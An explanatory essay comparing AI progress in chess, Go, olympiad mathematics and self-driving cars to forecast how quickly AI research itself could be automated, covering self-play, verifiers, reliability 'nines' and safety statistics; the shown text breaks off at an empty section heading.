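# Which past AI domain best predicts the pace of automating AI research

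## What it means to compare AI research with earlier AI domains

AI research and development is the work of making better AI systems. It includes finding training methods that get more out of the same computing power, gathering data, writing and debugging software, and testing the result. People did nearly all of this work until a few years ago. AI systems now do a growing share, and forecasters want to know how long it will take to automate the rest. AI has not yet taken over a whole field of research, so they look to fields that AI entered earlier, such as chess, Go, competition mathematics and driving, and ask which of them AI research will match in pace. An earlier field used this way is called a reference domain. Progress took decades longer in some of these fields than in others, so a forecast depends on which one the forecaster picks.

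A forecast about automating AI research matters more than one about chess because AI systems that do research could help build their successors, which chess programs do not do. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine cleverer than people could design an even better one. He called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out the step that Good left implicit, in which one system builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement, and Ord uses the term both for a system that improves its own files and for one that builds an entirely new system.

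Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe such an explosion roughly as advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less. They concentrate on software because a company can use an improved system for research almost at once, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. They also list factors that could slow progress: good ideas get harder to find, computing power and data run short, some tasks may resist automation, and long training runs can't be rushed. The futurist Ramez Naam gives these factors more weight. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself. Both works concern takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to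 far exceeding them.

A short takeoff would leave little time to react. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that capability gains could arrive faster than institutions can absorb them. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the AI developer Anthropic already plans for this possibility by tying security and monitoring measures to the point at which its AI lets it make two years of progress in one.

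### One turn of the research loop

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn more from the same text if training began with the easier passages. Choosing that question over many others is the first step in the research loop, and it takes her little time. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, and their accounts suggest that forming hypotheses is essential but quick, while coding and debugging take up much of the time.

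Next she designs the experiment. She decides to train two small models that differ only in the order of their training text, and chooses the test for comparing them in advance. She will want to train each model several times, because two runs of the same recipe can get different scores. Then she writes the code that sorts the text by difficulty and feeds it in, and starts the runs, which occupy expensive chips until they finish or crash.

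The result is hard to interpret. If the easy-first model scores slightly better, the gain may be real, it may be luck, or a bug may have given one model more text than the other. A failure is just as ambiguous. One researcher Owen interviewed imagined asking an AI agent, a system that works through a task by itself, to implement a method from a paper. If the agent reported that it had failed, it would be unclear whether the method doesn't work or the agent made a mistake. Another interviewee thought debugging help would be most useful for code that produces wrong numbers without throwing an error.

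Last, a researcher decides whether to scale the change up by using it in a much larger and more expensive training run. Chan and colleagues note that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales, though researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones. Small experiments can make a change look better or worse than it is at scale. For example, one of Owen's interviewees described training methods that never worked on small models but now work on large ones. So the researcher decides on incomplete evidence, then uses the results of the large run to help choose the next question.

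Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, divides the same cycle into six stages with more than sixty tasks in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The title refers to O\*NET, the database that economists use to break American occupations into tasks. Envisioning's glossary entry on the scheme, *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), lists the stages as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. The scheme is this detailed because forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure, and without a task list nobody can tell which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers. The Epoch researchers split tasks especially finely where they involve some "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a recipe.

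### Three meanings of pace

People who say that AI research will "go like chess" or "go like self-driving" may be talking about any of three quantities.

One measure of pace is the number of years AI takes to cross the human range, the span of skill between a weak or median human performer and the best one. In chess, skill can be measured by Elo rating, which is based on players' results against one another. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) sets the human range from about 800, a beginner's rating, to 2882, the highest rating any person had reached. A program played at about 800 in 1957, and the program Rybka reached 2902 in 2006, 49 years later. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, but winning a match does not establish a higher rating. The starting date is uncertain because it comes from a chart in a 1999 book whose sources AI Impacts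 could not find.

The answer also depends on the starting point. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses a Swedish rating list that begins in 1984 with a machine rated 1631, somewhat above the average player's 1500, and puts machines ahead of the best humans by 2005. Machines therefore took at least about 21 years to go from the level of an average player to beating the best, less than half the longer figure. Progress in Go was also slow, taking more than thirty years from beginner to superhuman according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020).

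Domains can also be compared by the time from a good demonstration to unsupervised use. In chess this took roughly no time, because a blunder only loses a game, so a program can play at its full strength with nobody watching. In driving the gap is long. A car that crosses town without a mistake has matched the skill of most adults, at least for that trip, so the difficulty arguably does not lie within the range of human skill. A person stays behind the wheel because of the long tail, the many rare situations that together cause most of the remaining failures of a system that usually works.

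*When Decades Become Days*, a commentary on the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, traces the origins of Google's Waymo project back twenty years and describes year after year of testing cars on the road, updating the software and testing again. In San Francisco, idle Waymo cars crowded into a rented parking lot beside two apartment buildings at night and began honking at one another. Apparently nobody on the development team had anticipated this, and the problem appeared only once a large fleet was in real use.

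The remaining sense of pace is how much faster a whole field produces results. This is the sense that matters for takeoff, but neither chess nor driving offers much precedent for it. The gain is called uplift, meaning how many times faster work goes with AI than without it. METR (2026), an independent group that assesses AI risk, separated uplift in speed from uplift in value in its survey of how technical workers use AI. Uplift in speed can overstate AI's benefit, because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing.

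Speeding up some research tasks also speeds up the whole by a smaller factor. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and the rest is unchanged, the total goes 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times faster. If 80% of the work goes ten times faster, the whole goes about 3.6 times faster, and even if that 80% took no time, the whole would go only 5 times faster. (The formula assumes that every task remains necessary in the same proportion, and researchers would partly get around it by doing more of the tasks AI had sped up.) Progress also depends on computing power and data as well as labour. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Greenblatt roughly guesses that AI which triples the pace of research labour makes overall AI progress about 1.6 times faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) separates the inputs, process and outputs of AI research.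 Of these, only the outputs, improvements in what the models can do, measure the pace of overall progress.

Two forecasters could therefore agree on the year in which AI matches human researchers and still expect very different progress in the decades afterwards. *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes how suddenly AI takes over AI research from how much faster the research then goes. By its account, the transition could take anything from months to decades, and progress could end up twice as fast or a hundred times as fast.

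### The reference-class problem

Judging a case by the record of similar cases is a respectable method. *Reference class forecasting* (2023) recounts its well-known origin story, in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was part of a team writing a new school curriculum. The record of comparable projects implied a 40% chance that the team would fail, and a colleague who knew the field rated the team slightly below average. Kahneman says the right answer was evident at the time and that he failed to act on it. Choosing the class was easy because the team was writing a curriculum and could be compared with other curriculum projects.

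AI research has no obvious reference class. *Multitudinous outside views* describes the general difficulty. Forecasters are supposed to start from the rate of similar events, but someone first has to decide which events are similar, and people will decide differently. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo complains that forecasters use the good reputation of reference classes to support much looser reasoning. He describes analogy as a reference class with lower standards, where the sample can be small and the similarity weak. By that definition, every comparison between AI research and a handful of earlier fields is an analogy. It can still be a good one, but there are no statistics to support it, so forecasters have to argue that the fields are similar.

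A surface resemblance between AI research and an earlier domain is a poor basis for predicting how fast AI research will be automated. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* warns against assuming that the tasks easiest for AI in future will be those that look to us like the tasks it does now. Two accurate descriptions of AI research can also make it resemble different domains, because each covers a different part of the job. Chan and colleagues think AI may automate it before most other work because it is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success, which makes it sound like a large game. The Epoch AI article describes someone coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success or failure, which sounds more like running a fleet of cars.

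Two fields are comparable for forecasting when they share the features that set their pace, whatever else they have in common. A feature sets the pace if changing it would make progress faster or slower. For example, Waymo would presumably have needed fewer years on the road if a simulator could have scored every possible driving situation correctly and cheaply. Computer chess would have progressed more slowly if each game had taken a month to play.

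### Four causes of pace

Checkability comes first because so much recent progress depends on it. A verifier is anything that scores an attempt automatically, such as the result of a game, a proof checker or a suite of software tests. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. With a verifier, a model can learn from its own successful attempts without a human scoring them. The researcher with the easy-first training order has a partial verifier, because her test score is automatic but may not mean what she hopes.

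Required reliability is the highest failure rate people will accept from a system running alone. It determines how much of the long tail of rare cases developers must handle before the system can do so. In research, the required level is not obvious, because a failed experiment usually hurts nobody, but an unnoticed wrong result can waste months of later work.

The time and money each trial takes limit how much anyone can learn by trying. A chess program can play another game against itself in seconds, but training a frontier model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Even small experiments draw on the same limited supply of chips.

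AI research also relies on judgment, called research taste, to choose directions, select experiments and draw the right lessons from them. *When Decades Become Days* describes this work as hit-and-miss even for staff who are famous for their taste. It is also the part of AI research that AI has least visibly taken over, since according to Sarma and colleagues no disclosed system sets its own research agenda.

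These causes trade off against one another, since better taste reduces the number of trials needed and taste matters less when each trial takes fewer resources. *When Decades Become Days* tries to account for the most extreme speed-up in *AI 2027*, a factor of 2,500. On paper, it can be reached by choosing experiments ten times better, learning five times more from each, avoiding the bugs that would have spoiled half of them and using a twenty-fifth of the computing power per experiment, because these gains multiply. Each of them would be a remarkable achievement by itself.

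Chess is at the easy end on all four counts. The rules determine the result of every game, a loss harms nobody, playing another game takes almost no resources, and nobody has to decide which problem is worth working on. Machines still took about half a century to get from beginner to champion, so progress can be slow even in a field that is easy in all these ways, until there is enough hardware and there are methods that can exploit it.

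## Games and competition mathematics

Computers can play and score games quickly, so a chess or Go program can learn by playing against itself millions of times, a method called self-play. Its best-known success came in Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory with stones. Chess programs had long judged positions by rules of thumb, such as how much each piece is worth, and searched through millions of continuations. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody found rules of thumb that worked for Go, so programs had to learn what a good position looks like.

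DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first trained its program AlphaGo on records of human games. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, it began with random moves, reached superhuman level after a couple of days and about five million games against itself, and won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee.

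### How self-play works

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presents AlphaZero, which turns the Go method into a single design that learns chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It plays a game, scores it, updates its neural network and repeats.

To choose a move, AlphaZero feeds the current position into the network, which outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end. AlphaZero then runs 800 simulations from that position, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet explored much. The moves it explores most often are usually better than the network's immediate suggestions, because looking ahead exposes traps. AlphaZero picks its move based on these search results, then does the same for each side in turn until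 the game ends.

The rules score a finished game as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so no person has to judge the result.

Next, AlphaZero adjusts the network to reduce this quantity, added up over many positions:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here *z* is the actual result and *v* is the value the network predicted. For each move *a*, *p*(*a*) is the network's probability and π(*a*) is the probability the search produced. The last term discourages very large network weights, θ. If the network predicted 0.2 for a player who went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training raises the prediction for such positions. If the network gave a move a probability of 10% and the search gave it 60%, the second term pulls the network's probability towards 60%. The network gradually learns to immediately suggest moves that previously took 800 simulations to find.

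The updated network plays the next games. Its searches start from better suggestions, so they find better moves, which the network then learns. Because the network plays against itself, its opponent never becomes too weak to learn from or too strong to beat.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training and 21 million games of Go in 34 hours. After four hours it was better at chess than Stockfish, a champion chess program, and after eight hours it was better at Go than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest, although it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

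These training times are short partly because so many games ran at once. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips just to generate the games. McAllester (2020) calculates in *AlphaZero Results* that AlphaGo Zero's three-day run included about eight years of thinking time, because roughly a thousand computations ran in parallel.

### Why chess took decades

Chess programs could always check whether they had won, and researchers tried to use this long before AlphaZero. Silver and colleagues describe several attempts. In 1995, NeuroChess used a neural network trained to predict game results, and it won only 13% of its games against GnuChess, an ordinary chess program. In 2000, Beal and Smith published work in which a program learned the values of the pieces purely through self-play. In 2015, the program Giraffe reached about the level of an international master through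 self-play, still far below the best chess programs of the time.

These programs had the same perfect verifier as AlphaZero, so the verifier can't explain why AlphaZero did so much better. One likely reason is the search method. The earlier programs used alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side will choose its best available move, so a large error in evaluating one position can pass up the search and decide the move. AlphaZero averages over many positions, so its errors tend to cancel out. Silver and colleagues suggest that this averaging let it benefit from a deep neural network, which can represent far more about a position than a list of piece values can but also makes odd mistakes.

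Conventional chess programs improved through faster chips and the work of programmers. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* tries to separate the two by playing old and new versions of Stockfish against each other with different amounts of thinking time. It attributes 30–50% of the recent rating gain to computing power and the rest to better algorithms.

That estimate covers programs that were already superhuman, but a rough calculation for the earlier period gives a similar picture. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, puts the gain from each doubling of hardware at 30 to 60 Elo points. If computing power doubled every two years, the 49 years that programs took to get from beginner to champion contained about 25 doublings, worth roughly 750 to 1,500 points. A beginner and the best human player are 2,082 points apart, so better programs must have supplied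 much of the difference. (Hardware may have mattered more for weak programs, in which case this calculation understates its share.)

A verifier therefore made fast progress in chess possible, but researchers also needed enough computing power to play huge numbers of games and a learning method that could use the results to improve play. Once they had all three, a day of training was enough.

### How wide is the human range?

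Other games also took AI a long time. AI Impacts dates the crossing in Go from some time before 1987 to 2017. Grace gives about two decades for backgammon. IBM's TD-Gammon, another program that learned by self-play, came close to the best backgammon players in the early 1990s. Grace describes progress in poker as gradual too. In 2017 Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, and in 2019 its successor Pluribus beat professionals at the six-player game.

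These figures should surprise anyone who expected AI to pass quickly from ordinary to exceptional ability. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected this, and Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* sets out his reasoning. People see the gap between an average person and Einstein as large because they spend their lives comparing people with one another. But the gap is tiny compared with the one between a mouse and a chimpanzee, whether measured by brain structure or by the amount of evolution needed to cross it. An AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might therefore match an average person one day and Einstein the next.

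Grace finds few clear cases in which AI took only years to go from below human level to above it, and those tend to be easy or narrow tasks. In chess, for example, programs spent about four decades beating steadily better players. Image classification may be one of the exceptions, since AI Impacts (2020) estimates that AI took three years to go from an untrained to a trained person's level on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs.

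Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing and tried to reconcile it with Grace's data. He took one explanation from Grace, that harmful mutations make some brains work less well than others, much as removing random parts makes a machine worse. On this account, the spread in human ability is weak evidence of how hard it would be to design a better brain. Alexander accepted the biology but thought it left the main puzzle unsolved, because the gap between a mouse and an average person should still be much larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

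Alexander also considers whether chess is a bad measure. Human brains did not evolve to play it, so a poor player may use very little of the brain's power and a master much more. But brains do seem well suited to driving, and his impression was that self-driving cars had also stalled for a while between the worst drivers and the best. Another possible explanation is that programs are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so their overall level falls in between. Alexander thinks this happens, but he finds it odd that the average lands inside the human range so often.

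Alexander's last suggestion is that the range of human intelligence is enormous. If people are far more intelligent than other animals, they can differ widely and still all be cleverer than a chimpanzee. AI improving at a steady rate would then take a long time to cross the human range in scientific planning, as it did in chess. But evolution produced human intelligence from something like a chimpanzee's in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He reaches no firm conclusion.

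Using chess to measure the range has another problem. A reader commenting on Grace's article pointed out that grandmasters differ from beginners largely in how much they have practised. The gap between them may reflect training for one task more than general intelligence.

Separating calendar time from training time makes the dispute easier to settle. Grace is right about calendar time in games. But AlphaZero went from random moves to well beyond any human chess player in under four hours, so its training run looks like Yudkowsky's picture. The history of Go shows both patterns. In 1997 the best program needed an 11-stone head start to beat an eleven-year-old, and nearly two decades of mostly gradual improvement followed. As of September 2015, no program had beaten a professional without a head start, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee.

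Researchers spent most of the years finding a method and waiting for the hardware to run it. How quickly AI crosses the human range in research therefore depends on whether existing training methods are enough or people still have to invent new ones.

### Learning from answers that a computer can check

A language model can learn mathematics through reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The model attempts each problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, but a language model can't learn mathematics that way because a mathematics problem has no opponent.

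A widely used version, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, judges each attempt against the others in its group. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model solves a problem in two of eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. If only one of the eight attempts were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, so a rarer success has a stronger effect.

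If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so the top of the fraction is zero for every attempt. The standard deviation is also zero, but in practice programmers add a tiny number to the bottom to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from these rewards, however much computing power the attempts used. It also learns nothing if all eight attempts succeed.

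This limits the method to problems that the model can already solve occasionally. If it has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, all eight attempts will fail about 43% of the time. At 1%, all eight will fail about 92% of the time. Self-play avoids this difficulty because every game that isn't a draw has a winner. Language model developers have to find problems of suitable difficulty, although a problem that is too hard now can become useful once the model has improved on easier ones.

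The reward also depends only on the final answer, so a model gets full credit for a correct guess and none for a good argument with a single slip at the end. In contests that require proofs, graders have to check the whole argument.

### From a silver medal to a perfect score

In the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), teams of school pupils from around the world compete on six problems over two days. Each proof earns up to seven points, for a maximum of 42.

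In 2024 two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. They worked in formal languages, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to the software developer Simon Willison, someone had to translate the problems into these languages by hand, and the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others.

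A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reached gold level with 35 points, solving five problems. According to The Express Tribune, Google used a general-purpose model, Gemini Deep Think, which wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour limit. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that IMO coordinators graded its work by the same criteria they applied to students. OpenAI initially relied on former medallists to grade its model's proofs, according to Particle.news' *DeepMind and OpenAI AI Models Earn Gold Medal Scores*.

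The IMO gold medals made AI's progress look larger than it was. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Of the 630 students, 67 also won gold and five got full marks, so the models were still some way from the top of the human range. The models that won gold were also experimental. *MathArena* (2025) tested models including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same problems, and they scored below 40%.

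Several companies claimed perfect scores at the 2026 maths Olympiad in Shanghai. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported a perfect 42 points for dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote). The telecoms company Huawei claimed the same score for its system Celia. Only seven of the 666 human contestants earned full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

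These claims rest on different kinds of grading. Xiaohongshu says it submitted its solutions to the IMO organisers, who released the problems to companies only after the students had finished. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that the organisers officially graded both Xiaohongshu's and Huawei's solutions. It distinguishes these results from a test by the investor Deedy Das, who reported full marks for four more models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded his test.

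Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 5, without official grading. The model wrote four solutions to each problem, and a panel of three AI models judged all 24 correct. Human experts then graded one preselected solution per problem and gave each full marks. The human grading makes this better evidence than a score from AI graders alone, though Anthropic chose the procedure and was testing its own product.

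Even on officially graded results alone, AI went from silver level to a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in two years. The contest can't measure further progress because the maximum score is 42.

Progress was faster still on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score on Tier 4, the hardest level, was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. About 14 months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

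The early score is from the original 50 problems, while Astra was tested on a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that the update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Changes to the test could hardly account for a rise from 5% to nearly 98%, but the corrections show that even in mathematics, an automatic check is only as good as the answers people put into it. A near-perfect score on one benchmark also doesn't mean that AI has mastered mathematics. Castelvecchi's *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the best model solved only six out of ten previously unseen problems in the First Proof set.

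### What the comparison predicts for AI research

Games and contest mathematics support a forecast only for research tasks that meet four conditions. A computer must be able to score an attempt, it must be practical to make many attempts, and failed attempts must do no harm. Current models must also succeed occasionally, or they will have nothing to learn from. One example is rewriting a piece of training software so that it runs faster and still gives the same output.

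The recent record in mathematics suggests that, on tasks like this, AI could go from competent to as good as the best people in about one to three years. It would probably keep improving after that. AI Impacts notes that chess programs improved for about 11 more years after they passed the best human players.

Chess met nearly all these conditions in 1957 but still took half a century, because nobody then had a learning method that could exploit them or the hardware to run it. Developers now have both for mathematics and code, where answer keys and test suites can score results. Checkable research tasks therefore look more like Go just before AlphaGo Zero than like chess in the 1950s.

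The comparison doesn't show when the rest of the job would be automated. It also doesn't show how much faster AI research as a whole would go, since the tasks AI can't yet do would limit the overall speedup.

A more serious objection is that people had settled the rules, the goal and the method of scoring before the learning began. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to work out the position after any sequence of moves, recognise the end of a game and score the result. AI research has no such rules, so nobody can calculate how a new training method will turn out without running it, and "a better model" is a much vaguer goal than checkmate.

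Olympiad mathematics partly answers this objection. Models now write good proofs in ordinary language, which no simple rule can score. Anthropic calls grading such proofs challenging and subjective, yet its panel of AI graders agreed with its human experts on the solutions that both marked. Automatic scoring may therefore extend to some work that used to need a human judge. The agreement is limited evidence, though, because those solutions were all correct, so it doesn't show whether the AI graders would catch a bad proof. The AI graders also used marking guides that Anthropic had checked against published solutions, which don't exist for new research.

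The objection still holds for the choice of problem. An olympiad contestant knows that every question has an answer that a gifted teenager can find in a few hours, whereas a researcher who wonders whether a model should train on easier passages first doesn't know if there is anything to find. She would have to turn her question into a task with a score before an AI could practise on it as AlphaZero practised chess, and a high score would help her only if it measured what she wanted to know.

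## Self-driving cars

A car can't learn to drive the way AlphaZero learned chess, because a car that learned from its own crashes would injure people, and no simulator contains everything that happens on a road. Cars could therefore complete impressive trips many years before companies would send them out without a driver.

### From demonstrations to paid rides

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the first demonstrations of self-driving date to the 1980s. He gave the example of a Carnegie Mellon University truck that drove itself along roads in 1986.

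Progress became much faster when DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held three races for driverless vehicles. In March 2004 no vehicle finished the 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert, and the best covered just over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. In 2007 six teams completed a course through a mock town, where vehicles had to obey traffic law and deal with other cars. Google hired several of the leading competitors and started its own project in 2009.

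Companies expected the rest to follow soon. In 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promised that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017. In 2019 he predicted a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020. General Motors planned to launch a robotaxi service in 2019 but postponed it.

These forecasters had seen cars that drove very well. Karpathy recalled a perfect ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014, when he thought the technology was very close. In 2015 Google let a blind man ride alone through Austin. But the Google project, which became Waymo in 2016, didn't open a driverless service to the general public until October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix. That was 11 years after the project began, about six years after Karpathy's ride and 34 years after the truck. Karpathy rejects even 2020 as an end date, because by self-driving he means cars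 so widespread that people no longer need a driving licence.

Waymo's weekly paid rides have since grown from about 50,000 in May 2024 to more than 500,000 earlier in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) reports that Waymo serves 15 American cities.

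Tesla started later, and its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without a human monitor in the car by late July 2026 and over a million by early September (James, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, 2026). In December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but that total may include supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). In November Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on the Texas register for driverless operation and Waymo had 1,321, though some of those cars may not carry passengers yet (Teslarati, *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever*, 2026). In China, Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, and Pony.ai and WeRide run smaller services.

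The best safety data come from Waymo, whose cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is about three such crashes instead of 58.

Waymo produced these figures itself, but it publishes the underlying data, and its method has passed peer review. The comparison leaves out human driving on freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Within those limits, there is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers.

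### The march of nines

Karpathy explains the long wait as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine, one that works 99% of the time has its second, and he thinks each further nine takes the same amount of work. He estimates that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years, or roughly one every two years. (METR, which has measured how long Tesla's system drives between failures, found slower growth there than in AI's software work.)

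Driving requires very high reliability. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so they drive 99.9999989% of miles without killing anyone, or nearly eight nines of reliability.

Each additional nine of reliability is hard to reach because the remaining failures are rare. Suppose a fleet drives 10,000 miles a day and makes a serious mistake every 1,000 miles, which gives its engineers ten new mistakes to study each day. After two more nines, the cars make a mistake every 100,000 miles, so the engineers have to wait ten days for each one.

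The remaining mistakes also have less in common. Teaching Waymo's cars not to honk at one another in a parking lot doesn't help them with roadworks. Any change may break something that used to work, so engineers have to test everything again.

On this reasoning, each nine of reliability should take ten times as much driving as the last. That can still fit Karpathy's claim that each nine takes the same amount of work, if the fleet keeps growing. Waymo's rides increased about tenfold in two years, so its engineers could have cut the failure rate tenfold in that time and still seen as many failures each week as before.

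Waymo's cars still fail in rare situations. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) notes that Waymo had recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June and had changed its software since then.

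Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, offers an explanation in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He thinks the cars can identify everything on a road but often can't understand the context. For example, a car can detect every cone in front of it without working out that the road is closed.

### Proving that a car is safe

Engineers also have to show that a car has reached the required standard. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to be driven to show that they are as safe as human drivers.

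Let *R* be the probability that a car completes a mile without a death. If every mile carries the same independent risk, the probability of completing *n* miles in a row without a death is *R*ⁿ. A dangerous car could manage a short run by luck, so the test has to be long enough to make such luck unlikely. For a confidence level *C*, the formula is

C = 1 − Rⁿ, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

At the human death rate, *R* is 0.9999999891 and ln(*R*) is about −0.0000000109. For 95% confidence, we divide ln(0.05), which is about −2.996, by ln(*R*) to get about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

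The same formula gives the distance for other standards:

| Failure rate to rule out | Faultless miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| One failure in 10 miles | 28 |
| One failure in 1,000 miles | about 3,000 |
| Human rate of reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | about 3.9 million |
| Human rate of deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | about 275 million |

A perfect demonstration is therefore weak evidence that a car is safe. After 28 faultless miles, an observer can be confident only that the car fails less than once every ten miles. Karpathy's ride in 2014 could have gone just as well in a car that was far too dangerous to drive unsupervised.

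The 275 million miles are also a minimum, because the figure is for driving with no deaths. By the same method, one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate like the human one to within 20%, and that about 96 people would die during those miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates in the billions from RAND, Volvo and the driver-assistance company Mobileye for relying on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The 275 million figure doesn't have this problem because it comes from the exact formula above.

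Another objection applies to both figures. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's post to a mailing list on system safety, argues that developers have evidence from design and earlier tests before they put a car on the road, so the useful question is how much confidence the driving adds.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come close to RAND's minimum, but that minimum applies only if nobody died, and Waymo's figure for serious crashes combines deaths with serious injuries. The human benchmarks also differ, since RAND used all American driving and Waymo used city streets.

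Waymo also opened its service before it had this proof, after reviewing its own safety evidence, and then used the service to collect more. A few million miles of driving can be enough to show that a fleet causes fewer injuries, but showing that it causes fewer deaths takes far longer. So the difficulty of proving a low death rate in advance probably delayed the cars less than Kalra and Paddock's calculation suggests.

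### What held the cars back

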